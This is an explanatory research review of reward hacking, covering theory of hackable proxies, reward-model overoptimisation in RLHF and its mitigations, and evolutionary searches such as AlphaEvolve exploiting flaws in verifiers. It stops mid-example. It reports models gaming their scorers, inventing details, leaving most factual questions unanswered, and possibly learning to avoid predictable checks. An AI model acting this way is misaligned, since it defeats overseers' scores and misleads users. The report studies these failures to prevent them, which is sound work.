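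Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the score covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. If V has diminishing returns and the constraint has rising costs, this converges to the best possible state. Starting from (1, 1, 10), the first step trades the third good for the first and reaches (5.5, 1, 5.5). The next two steps can lead to (5.5, 3.25, 3.25) and then (4.375, 3.25, 4.375). V rises from 5.16 to 5.69, then 5.95, then 5.99.

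The same reviewer pointed out that calculating sensitivities requires knowing V, and that a person who knew V could give it to the robot. This objection is strongest when nobody has noticed that the omitted attribute matters. It is weaker when people would notice a shortage of that attribute, because someone who sees too little of the third good can stop the robot even if they can't write a formula for V. Both remedies also depend on the robot leaving the person free to intervene.

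### Unhackable proxies

These remedies rely on a person to supervise the score. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether an imperfect score could be safe without supervision. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Two rewards are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. Otherwise they are *unhackable*. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged doesn't make them hackable.

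In one example, a robot may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each reward lists a value for each room, in that order.

| True values | Stated values | Hackable? | A pair the stated values rank wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

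In the first row, leaving out the kitchen is harmless because it is worth no more than either of the other rooms. In the second row, the two omitted rooms together are worth more than the attic, so the robot can gain a point on the stated objective while losing one on the true objective.

The table covers only cases where the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the first pair becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen, every time, earns 0 under the stated reward and 1 under the true one.

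Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the policy set includes all randomised policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because total reward is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits weighted less. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts. When two directions differ, some small step raises one total and lowers the other, so any set with room for small steps in every direction contains a pair of policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Keeping only policies that come close to the highest stated reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still have that room.

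With a finite set of policies, however, there is nearly always an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. One way to find it is to gradually rotate the true reward towards a reward that reverses its ranking of some pair of policies, stopping just before the first reversal, when the two policies tie. Ties are allowed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal.

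This guarantee may have little practical value, since the new reward might do no more than give two policies equal value. In a tiny environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found 12 possible rankings. For each ranking, only one of the six pairs of policies could be made equal without making the whole reward constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a counterpart of the impossibility result for an agent that has the right reward but an inaccurate model of its environment. In that case, there is no general guarantee even for a finite set of policies.

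Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", but it doesn't support their further conclusion that these rewards "cannot be safely optimized". Two rewards count as hackable if they rank a single pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never reach either policy. A score with independent, normally distributed errors ranks many pairs wrongly, yet choosing the highest-scoring option is still best. The definition also treats a reward as hackable when an excellent policy scores badly, as with a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

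Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition closer to the practical concern, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) adopt it in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The definition assumes a stated reward that correlates with the true reward on what a reference policy normally does. Hacking occurs if optimising the stated reward produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. If (1, 1, 10) is the reference and we ignore the correlation requirement, ending at (6, 6, 0) would count as hacking, but ending at (5, 5, 2) would not, even though V has already passed its peak.

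### Policies as points in a polytope

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses visit counts to explain why a true reward can rise and then fall during training. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the points fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners like a cube, but usually with many more dimensions. Every corner is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. A reward is a direction in this space. The policies with the highest total reward lie furthest in that direction, and at least one of them is a corner.

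The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, and an angle of zero means they rank all policies identically. Before measuring it, Karwowski and colleagues discard any part of a reward that makes no difference between policies. Omitting a variable changes a reward's direction. If V gives equal weight to three features and U leaves one out, the angle before this adjustment is about 35 degrees. If U leaves out two, it is about 55 degrees.

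Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises U fastest. At first it moves straight along U, and if the angle between U and V is below 90 degrees, V rises too. When the path reaches a face, it slides along the face in the direction that raises U fastest, which may lead away from V.

For example, suppose U and V are 30 degrees apart and the path along the face is 70 degrees from U, on the side away from V, so that it is 100 degrees from V. If both rewards have length 1, each unit of distance raises U by cos 70°, or 0.34, and changes V by cos 100°, or −0.17. On a face where the path was only 50 degrees from U, V would rise by cos 80°, or 0.17.

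Karwowski and colleagues prove that U rises more and more slowly per unit of distance along such a path, so every new face turns the path further from U's direction. V is therefore more likely to fall late in training, though a smaller angle between the rewards makes a fall less likely. They expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path, because these methods resemble gradient ascent, but they do not prove this.

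They then measured how often V falls in small artificial environments, such as grid mazes, trees of decisions and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew two random rewards, took one as V, and blended it with the other in different proportions to produce ten stated rewards. In 19.3 percent of all experiments, V was lower at full optimisation than at some earlier stage.

This figure isn't an estimate for real systems, because it counts any fall in V, however small, and random blends are probably not much like the mistakes designers make. But it does show that a hackable reward need not cause harm. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that every stated reward at a nonzero angle from V is hackable, yet in most of these experiments optimising U as far as possible caused no fall in V.

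### Early stopping and its cost

A designer who doesn't know V but knows that its angle to U is at most θ can still stop in time. Let φ be the angle between the path's current direction and U. In the worst case, V leans a further θ away from the path, so V starts to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. That is the same as:

cos φ < sin θ

Here cos φ is the rate at which U rises per unit of distance, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. With θ = 30 degrees, training should stop when U rises at less than half the fastest possible rate. With θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 87 percent, so almost any bend in the path ends training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the rate only ever declines, this rule stops training at the point on the path with the best worst-case V.

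In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule always kept V from falling, though in about four out of five experiments V would not have fallen without it. The rule also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as V would fall in the worst case, even though most other rewards within the angle θ would continue to rise. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential, which seems right given these figures.

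The designer also needs a value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or by paying for expert judgements of the true reward. Overestimating θ only makes training stop earlier than necessary, but underestimating it removes the guarantee. Calculating visit counts also takes a lot of computation in large environments.

Liu and colleagues start from a correlation r between the stated and true rewards, which they measure on the behaviour of a reference policy. Their method trains a policy for the worst true reward that has this correlation. If the new policy raises the average stated reward by m standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

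r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

standard deviations. Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from the reference policy's. With r = 0.8 and m = 1, a divergence of 2 guarantees an improvement of 0.2. A divergence of 5 allows a loss of 0.4 for the same stated gain.

This is the polytope argument in another form, since r is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is its sine. The first term rewards movement along U and the second penalises movement in any other direction. Across five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method, which penalises only divergence, as expected from training for the worst case. They also report higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations.

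The bound applies only if everything the new policy does is something the reference policy sometimes does. Otherwise, the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward can be. This would be the case for the lagoon loop in CoastRunners if no human player had ever tried it.

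## Language models optimised against a learned reward

There is no formula for how helpful a language model's answer is, and judging whether an answer is helpful or accurate takes careful human work. OpenAI and other developers therefore train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict people's judgements, and optimise the language model against those predictions. U is the reward model's score, and V is what careful people would think of the answer.

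### How a reward model works

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer gives a single number instead of predicting the next word. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(a) − U(b))))

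Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If *a* scores one point higher than *b*, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that people prefer *a*. The penalty is the negative natural log of the probability given to the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose *a* and 1.31 if the person chose *b*. Both depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing.

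Best-of-n uses the finished reward model to rank candidates, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to change the policy, here the language model that writes the answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is the average score minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the original model. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

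The comparisons cover only a sample of possible answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. According to Wang and colleagues, policies commonly exploit length, agreement with the user, politeness and formatting, which correlate with approval in the training data and are easier to produce than better content. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

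### The gold-model experiment

Measuring how V changes as optimisation gets stronger is expensive, because the differences are small and each point on the curve needs many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a model in place of people. They defined V as the score given by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing.

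"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The paper trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels, then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. With both methods, the policy's gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

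With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score R, measured from the original policy's average:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

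Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients without listing their values, so this example uses invented ones. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. The gain there is 0.8 standard deviations of the gold score.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
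| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few candidates. The curve is broad near its peak, so an n several times too large or too small reduces the gain only slightly here. The gain wouldn't disappear until n reached about 24 million.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The gain disappears at e times the peak distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak came at 10 nats, as OpenAI typically saw in settings such as summarisation, all gains would be lost at about 74 nats under this formula. Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

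*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proposed its best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than if it had been fitted to those results afterwards.

They attribute α mostly to regressional effects and β to extremal ones. They suggest that the downturn in the gold score comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, since independent, normally distributed errors can't cause it. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

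### Proxy size, policy size and method

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and smaller values of β. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size. In the formula, the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak gold score by about a third.

More comparisons also helped, although the coefficients followed no simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same data did not improve it.

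A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one under the same optimisation. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

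Best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ in how efficiently they use KL divergence, but they looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n.

### How well the gold model stands in for people

The gold model is itself an imperfect reward model. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the paper gives the winning answers from the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy.

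| Candidates | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores the tornado above the sponge, which is the riddle's answer, and the gold model correctly reverses that order. But the gold model gives its highest score to the pothole. Although one question is weak evidence about averages, this one shows that an answer can have the highest V in the experiment and still be wrong.

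Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold and proxy models may make similar mistakes, which the experiment would miss. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. For example, in earlier work on human feedback, people approved of a robotic hand that had learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Tests with people are less complete. OpenAI found that people preferred WebGPT's answers significantly more often when it kept the best of four, but this shows only the rising part of the curve. Gao and colleagues also saw visually similar curves in the WebGPT setting. Tasks with checkable answers give better evidence that the decline is real. Gui and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy on code without using a gold model, so the drop can't be an artefact of one.

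### Where the rise and fall recurred

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall under PPO with a different family of models, using a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion.

The effect also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the result supports the general shape of the curve more than the particular formula. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

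In best-of-n, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows if true quality changes direction at most once as the stated score rises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* claims this result for any true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the earlier three-answer example had a fourth answer that was perfect, had the highest stated score and appeared once in a million draws. Expected quality would rise to 0.84 at four draws, fall to about 0.40 at a thousand and approach 1 at ten million. Without the condition on true quality, a developer who finds a peak can't be sure that it is the highest one.

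#### A plateau instead of a fall

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern. The policies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and were trained with a KL penalty against proxies of similar size. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models. Between 41 and 66 percent of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In this report's terms, this is the share of the increase in U that came from X. But the gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

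Some behaviours changed much more than that average. One proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. When asked about studies, laws or towns that did not exist, policies trained against it invented details 97 to 100 percent of the time, up from 83 to 95 percent before training. The other proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look up the answer. The Llama policy trained against that proxy left 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and its rate of correct answers fell from 35 to 2 percent. The gold scores came from general prompts, so their average could stay level even when a policy almost completely lost one ability.

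Some errors did not grow during training. Both proxies scored answers about the same whether or not they adopted a user's false suggestion, although the gold models rated answers that did so much lower. Training did not make the policies adopt these suggestions more often, because doing so earned no extra reward.

#### Weights, selection and prompts

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (September 2026), Wahi compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. In one of Wahi's production systems, a revised prompt raised a judging model's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The prompt had copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

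Wahi also works out an exact example with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimisation. Of its two scorers, one overrates two rare outputs and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The example models training the weights as free reweighting of the outputs, selection as best-of-n, and prompting as a one-parameter family of distributions. The table gives the true reward at each method's strongest setting. Two of the figures for the second scorer were calculated from the values in the paper.

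| Method | Scorer overrates rare outputs | Scorer overrates the common output |
|---|---|---|
| Free reweighting | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Restricted family | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With the first scorer, free reweighting and best-of-n both reach about 0.67 before declining, while the restricted family avoids most of the decline because it can't concentrate on the rarest output. That restriction doesn't help with the second scorer, whose error is already common. The example therefore shows that no method is safest for every error. It doesn't show that prompting is safer or riskier than training, because real prompts don't behave like a one-parameter family and Wahi reports no new experiments on language models.

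### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the effect of data more closely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt.

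The highest gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The exact form is therefore less certain than the finding that each further gain requires much more data.

Their theory explains why. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A general inequality limits the gain from moving K nats to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The tightest limit comes from setting t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the two terms equal and gives:

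gain ≤ σ√(2K)

This is why gold scores can rise at most in proportion to d. The number of comparisons sets a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N) above average. If a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt, even perfect use of the comparisons can't gain more than about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with log(pM).

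Aouad and colleagues' theory explains why quality rises and then levels off, but not why it later falls. Their best-case proxy scores each answer by its expected quality given the data, as Smith and Winkler's correction does, and optimising that proxy harder can't lower expected quality. A fall requires a proxy that extrapolates worse than this. They did not test human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

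### Ensembles and penalties for unusual answers

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so a cautious developer can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), both cautious methods removed any visible decline under best-of-n in tests with 12,500 answers per prompt. With PPO, they reduced the decline, but removing it completely also required a small KL penalty. Simply averaging the scores did not prevent overoptimisation under best-of-n when 25 percent of the labels were wrong.

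Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* gave one model three separate output layers and got gold scores similar to those of an ensemble of three models.

Neither version helps when all the members make the same mistake, because their disagreement is then zero. This is a practical problem because reward models with the same pretraining make correlated errors, according to earlier findings cited by Wang, Du and colleagues. If every member learned that long answers are good, a long, empty answer would get a high score with no penalty.

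*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unusual answers instead. It trains a predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, treats a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is atypical, and subtracts a penalty from that answer's score. In its tests, as n grew, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse, while the cautious version kept improving. The penalty applies to unusual answers whether they are good or bad, so it may rule out some excellent ones. It also can't correct scoring errors on typical answers, such as the one in Wahi's second scorer.

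### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. With the penalty, the gold score stopped rising sooner but was no higher at a given KL divergence. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers warned that these results might depend on their training settings.

The plateau that Wang, Du and colleagues observed is consistent with this. They attribute it to their penalty. The later drop was 0.067 standard deviations when the penalty's weight was 0.001, but at most 0.007 when the weight was 0.01 or 0.05. In both experiments, the penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not correct the score, and a developer still has to choose the weight without seeing V.

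The theorems on heavy tails showed that KL divergence can also stay small despite a dangerous change. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), on robot planners that optimise rewards learned from human preferences, notes earlier work showing that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where making some very rare outputs much more common added only 0.15 nats of KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. Like a penalty for unusual answers, a chi-squared penalty would be just as large if those outputs were good.

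### Fresh human judgements

Developers can also stop after a while, collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, their total gain is:

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

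The final term, βd log k, is the benefit of collecting fresh data. At a fixed total distance, each additional round adds less than the last. But if d can increase, every round can reach the peak of its own curve, and the formula gives a maximum gain k times as large as a single round's. The gain can't keep growing like this indefinitely, and Wang, Du and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which repeated rounds reduced the gap, but with diminishing gains. Even under the original assumptions, new rounds don't reduce the loss already included in α.

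Wang, Du and colleagues also tested checks during training. With some probability, they replaced an answer's proxy score with its gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score was too far above the gold score. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Raising the probability of a check from 2 to 20 percent increased the policy's win rate, as judged by other models, by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with severe penalties barely helped.

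Checking random answers worked as well, per check, as checking suspicious ones. When a fixed threshold decided which answers to check, slightly more answers than expected fell just below it. This is an early sign that policies may learn to avoid predictable checks. Checks in this experiment needed only a gold model, but in practice they would need a person who could recognise a bad answer.

### Training against correlated proxies

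Liu and colleagues also tested their worst-case training method, published in April 2026, on RLHF. They used a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. An ensemble gave only a limited improvement in average true reward over the original policy, and it did worse than the new method in the worst case. Across all their tests, they describe their method's average true reward only as competitive with the alternatives.

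The worst-case guarantee depends on r, the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and Liu and colleagues say that nobody has a principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for RLHF. At that correlation, the guarantee holds only in a narrow range. If training raises the proxy score by one standard deviation, the chi-squared divergence must be at least 1, and the bound guarantees an improvement only if the divergence is below about 1.19.

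The guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that the original policy never produced. When a trained policy behaved this way, Liu and colleagues excluded those episodes from the reward results and reported their frequency separately. Better training of the detector for such behaviour made it much less common in some tests, but the reported rewards don't measure how bad the excluded behaviour was.

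## Evolutionary search that exploits its scorer

A reward model learns to score answers from examples, so nobody can list in advance which answers it will score incorrectly. For many problems, a person can instead write a *verifier* by hand, a program that checks a proposed solution and scores it. Its author can read every line but may still have made wrong assumptions about which solutions the search will produce.

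Researchers in evolutionary computation have seen such assumptions fail since the 1990s. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose populations did something unexpected, sometimes exposing bugs in the researchers' code.

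### Falling creatures and an evolved circuit

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground in a short trial, hoping for creatures that walked. Some evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The simulator modeled the speed of the fall correctly, but Sims had not allowed for the energy a tall creature starts with because of its height. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

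Peter Krčah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, so a tall tower scored well without moving. He then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground. This ruled out motionless towers, but some creatures evolved a heavy top on a long pole and tipped over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air without a jump.

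Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and the score favoured a low force on the aircraft. Some controllers looked almost perfect only because of a flaw in the simulator. They braked hard enough to wreck a real aircraft, but the forces were too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded them as zero.

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field programmable gate array, a grid of small logic units whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which is configured with 1,800 bits and so allows about 10⁵⁴² circuits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock, although each unit reacts in a few nanoseconds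 and the tones' periods are about a hundred thousand times longer. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, measured over five half-second bursts of each.

Even this score needed a correction. A circuit that copies its input to its output is useless and should score zero, because both tones are high half the time. Small measurement effects gave such circuits slightly more than zero, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson added two calibration constants, which differ by only 0.7 percent, to bring these circuits' score to zero.

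With 50 circuits per generation, the output was clean after about 4,100 generations, and the run took two to three weeks. The best circuit used its logic gates as groups of transistors with continuously varying voltages, which digital designers try to avoid, rather than as logic. Thompson then held units at constant values, one after another, to see which mattered. Some units affected the result although no path connected them to the output. He suggests that they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a model of digital logic.

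Unlike the falling creatures, this circuit succeeded, because it did distinguish the tones. Thompson had wanted evolution to freely use the silicon's physics, and the unmodelled effects raised V along with U. But every test used the same corner of the same chip, so the score did not favour circuits that would also work elsewhere.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, a much more capable evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most of the problems, the goal is to find an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. They ran the search against verifiers that they had mostly written themselves.

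AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs. It starts with a few simple ones, and a verifier runs each program and scores what it produces. AlphaEvolve then gives some of the better programs to a large language model, which writes modified versions. The verifier scores these too, and the cycle repeats with the best of them. Older evolutionary methods make random changes, whereas a language model can make changes that suit the program's purpose and follow the user's advice.

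Suppose the task is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or four-sided loop. A conventional search would add and remove lines one at a time, but AlphaEvolve can evolve a program that draws the whole network. The best network has a short description as code, while the many mediocre ones may not, so a search through programs tends to favour elegant solutions.

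For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues went further and evolved programs that search. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and is scored on that object. The language model is slow and expensive to run, but a single call to it produces a program that can try millions of objects with little compute. Later programs start from the best object found so far, so the final result often comes from several specialised programs run in sequence.

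Searching over search programs doesn't change which objects are allowed, because the verifier still receives the same kind of object. But it greatly enlarges the set of methods, and therefore the set of objects the search can reach. In one problem, about placing points in a three-dimensional grid with no five on a sphere or a plane, the system beat earlier records set on faster hardware. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the thousands of unusual search methods it tried.

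The change also makes errors in the verifier more dangerous. Each evolved program searches for objects with high scores, and AlphaEvolve keeps the programs that do this best. If the verifier scores some objects too highly, the programs that are good at finding them survive. The change weakens the preference for simple objects too, since a search program can return a messy list of numbers as easily as a neat one.

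### Exploits in the verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions. In the first problem they tried, they wanted a function whose overlap with shifted copies of itself, divided by the square of its total area, stays large for every shift between 0 and 1. Under an earlier theorem, the smallest of these ratios can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function that scored above the proven limit.

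Numerical integration fails in this way because it samples a function at only finitely many points. A program that estimates area by averaging a function's height at 1,000 points will report a large area for a function with a narrow spike at each of those points, even though the true area is close to zero. Such a function would not come up by chance, but it is easy to write down.

The same weakness arises whenever a condition must hold everywhere but the verifier checks it only at selected points. For example, a verifier that tested only multiples of 0.1 would accept x² − 0.7x + 0.12 as non-negative, although it equals −0.0025 at x = 0.35. A finer grid would catch this polynomial but could still miss one that dips below zero over a shorter interval.

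#### Points almost on top of each other

Another problem, from the mathematician Paul Erdős, is whether a convex polygon exists in which every vertex has four other vertices at exactly the same distance from it. Computers round most numbers, so the first verifier accepted distances that agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve passed by placing many of the vertices in almost the same location.

This works because four points can be placed close together on one side of a circle of diameter 1, with four more directly opposite. The eight points form a convex polygon, and each is almost equally far from all four points on the other side. If neighbouring points in a cluster are a hundred-thousandth apart, those four distances differ by less than a billionth.

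Georgiev and colleagues changed the score to fix the polygon's diameter at 1 and divide the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. The square is needed because, in the eight-point polygon, the differences between distances shrink with the square of the spacing, so dividing by the spacing only once would still have let the error go to zero. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, as earlier mathematicians had, but it found none with four.

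#### Straight lines under a curve

One exploit, which did not involve rounding, arose in a problem about how few triangles a network can have when it contains a given share of all possible connections. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the exact answer, a curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. To see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve, the researchers asked it for 100 networks and plotted each one's share of triangles against its share of connections. They then joined the points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

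The area soon fell below that of the true curve, which is impossible for real networks. A straight line between two points on an upward-bulging arc runs below the arc, and AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible. For example, one simple network has half of all possible connections and no triangles, and another has two thirds of the connections and 22.2 percent of the possible triangles. On the straight line between them, a network with 60 percent of the connections would have 13.3 percent of the triangles, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 14.2 percent.

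The repair uses two facts that hold for all large networks. Removing connections can't create triangles, and adding a small share of connections raises the share of triangles by at most three times as much. Each submitted network therefore gives a proven upper limit on the curve on both sides of it, and the new score used only those limits. Between the two simple networks, the limit at 60 percent is 22.2 percent, well above the true value of 14.2 percent. AlphaEvolve could now get credit for 14.2 percent only by submitting a network that achieves it. With this score, its points converged to the correct curve.

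#### An oracle that gave away the answer

In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units. Looking up the function's value at one point cost 1 unit, and asking a language model a question cost 10. The model knew the function but had been told never to reveal it completely. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred hidden functions, so they could afford only a very cheap model.

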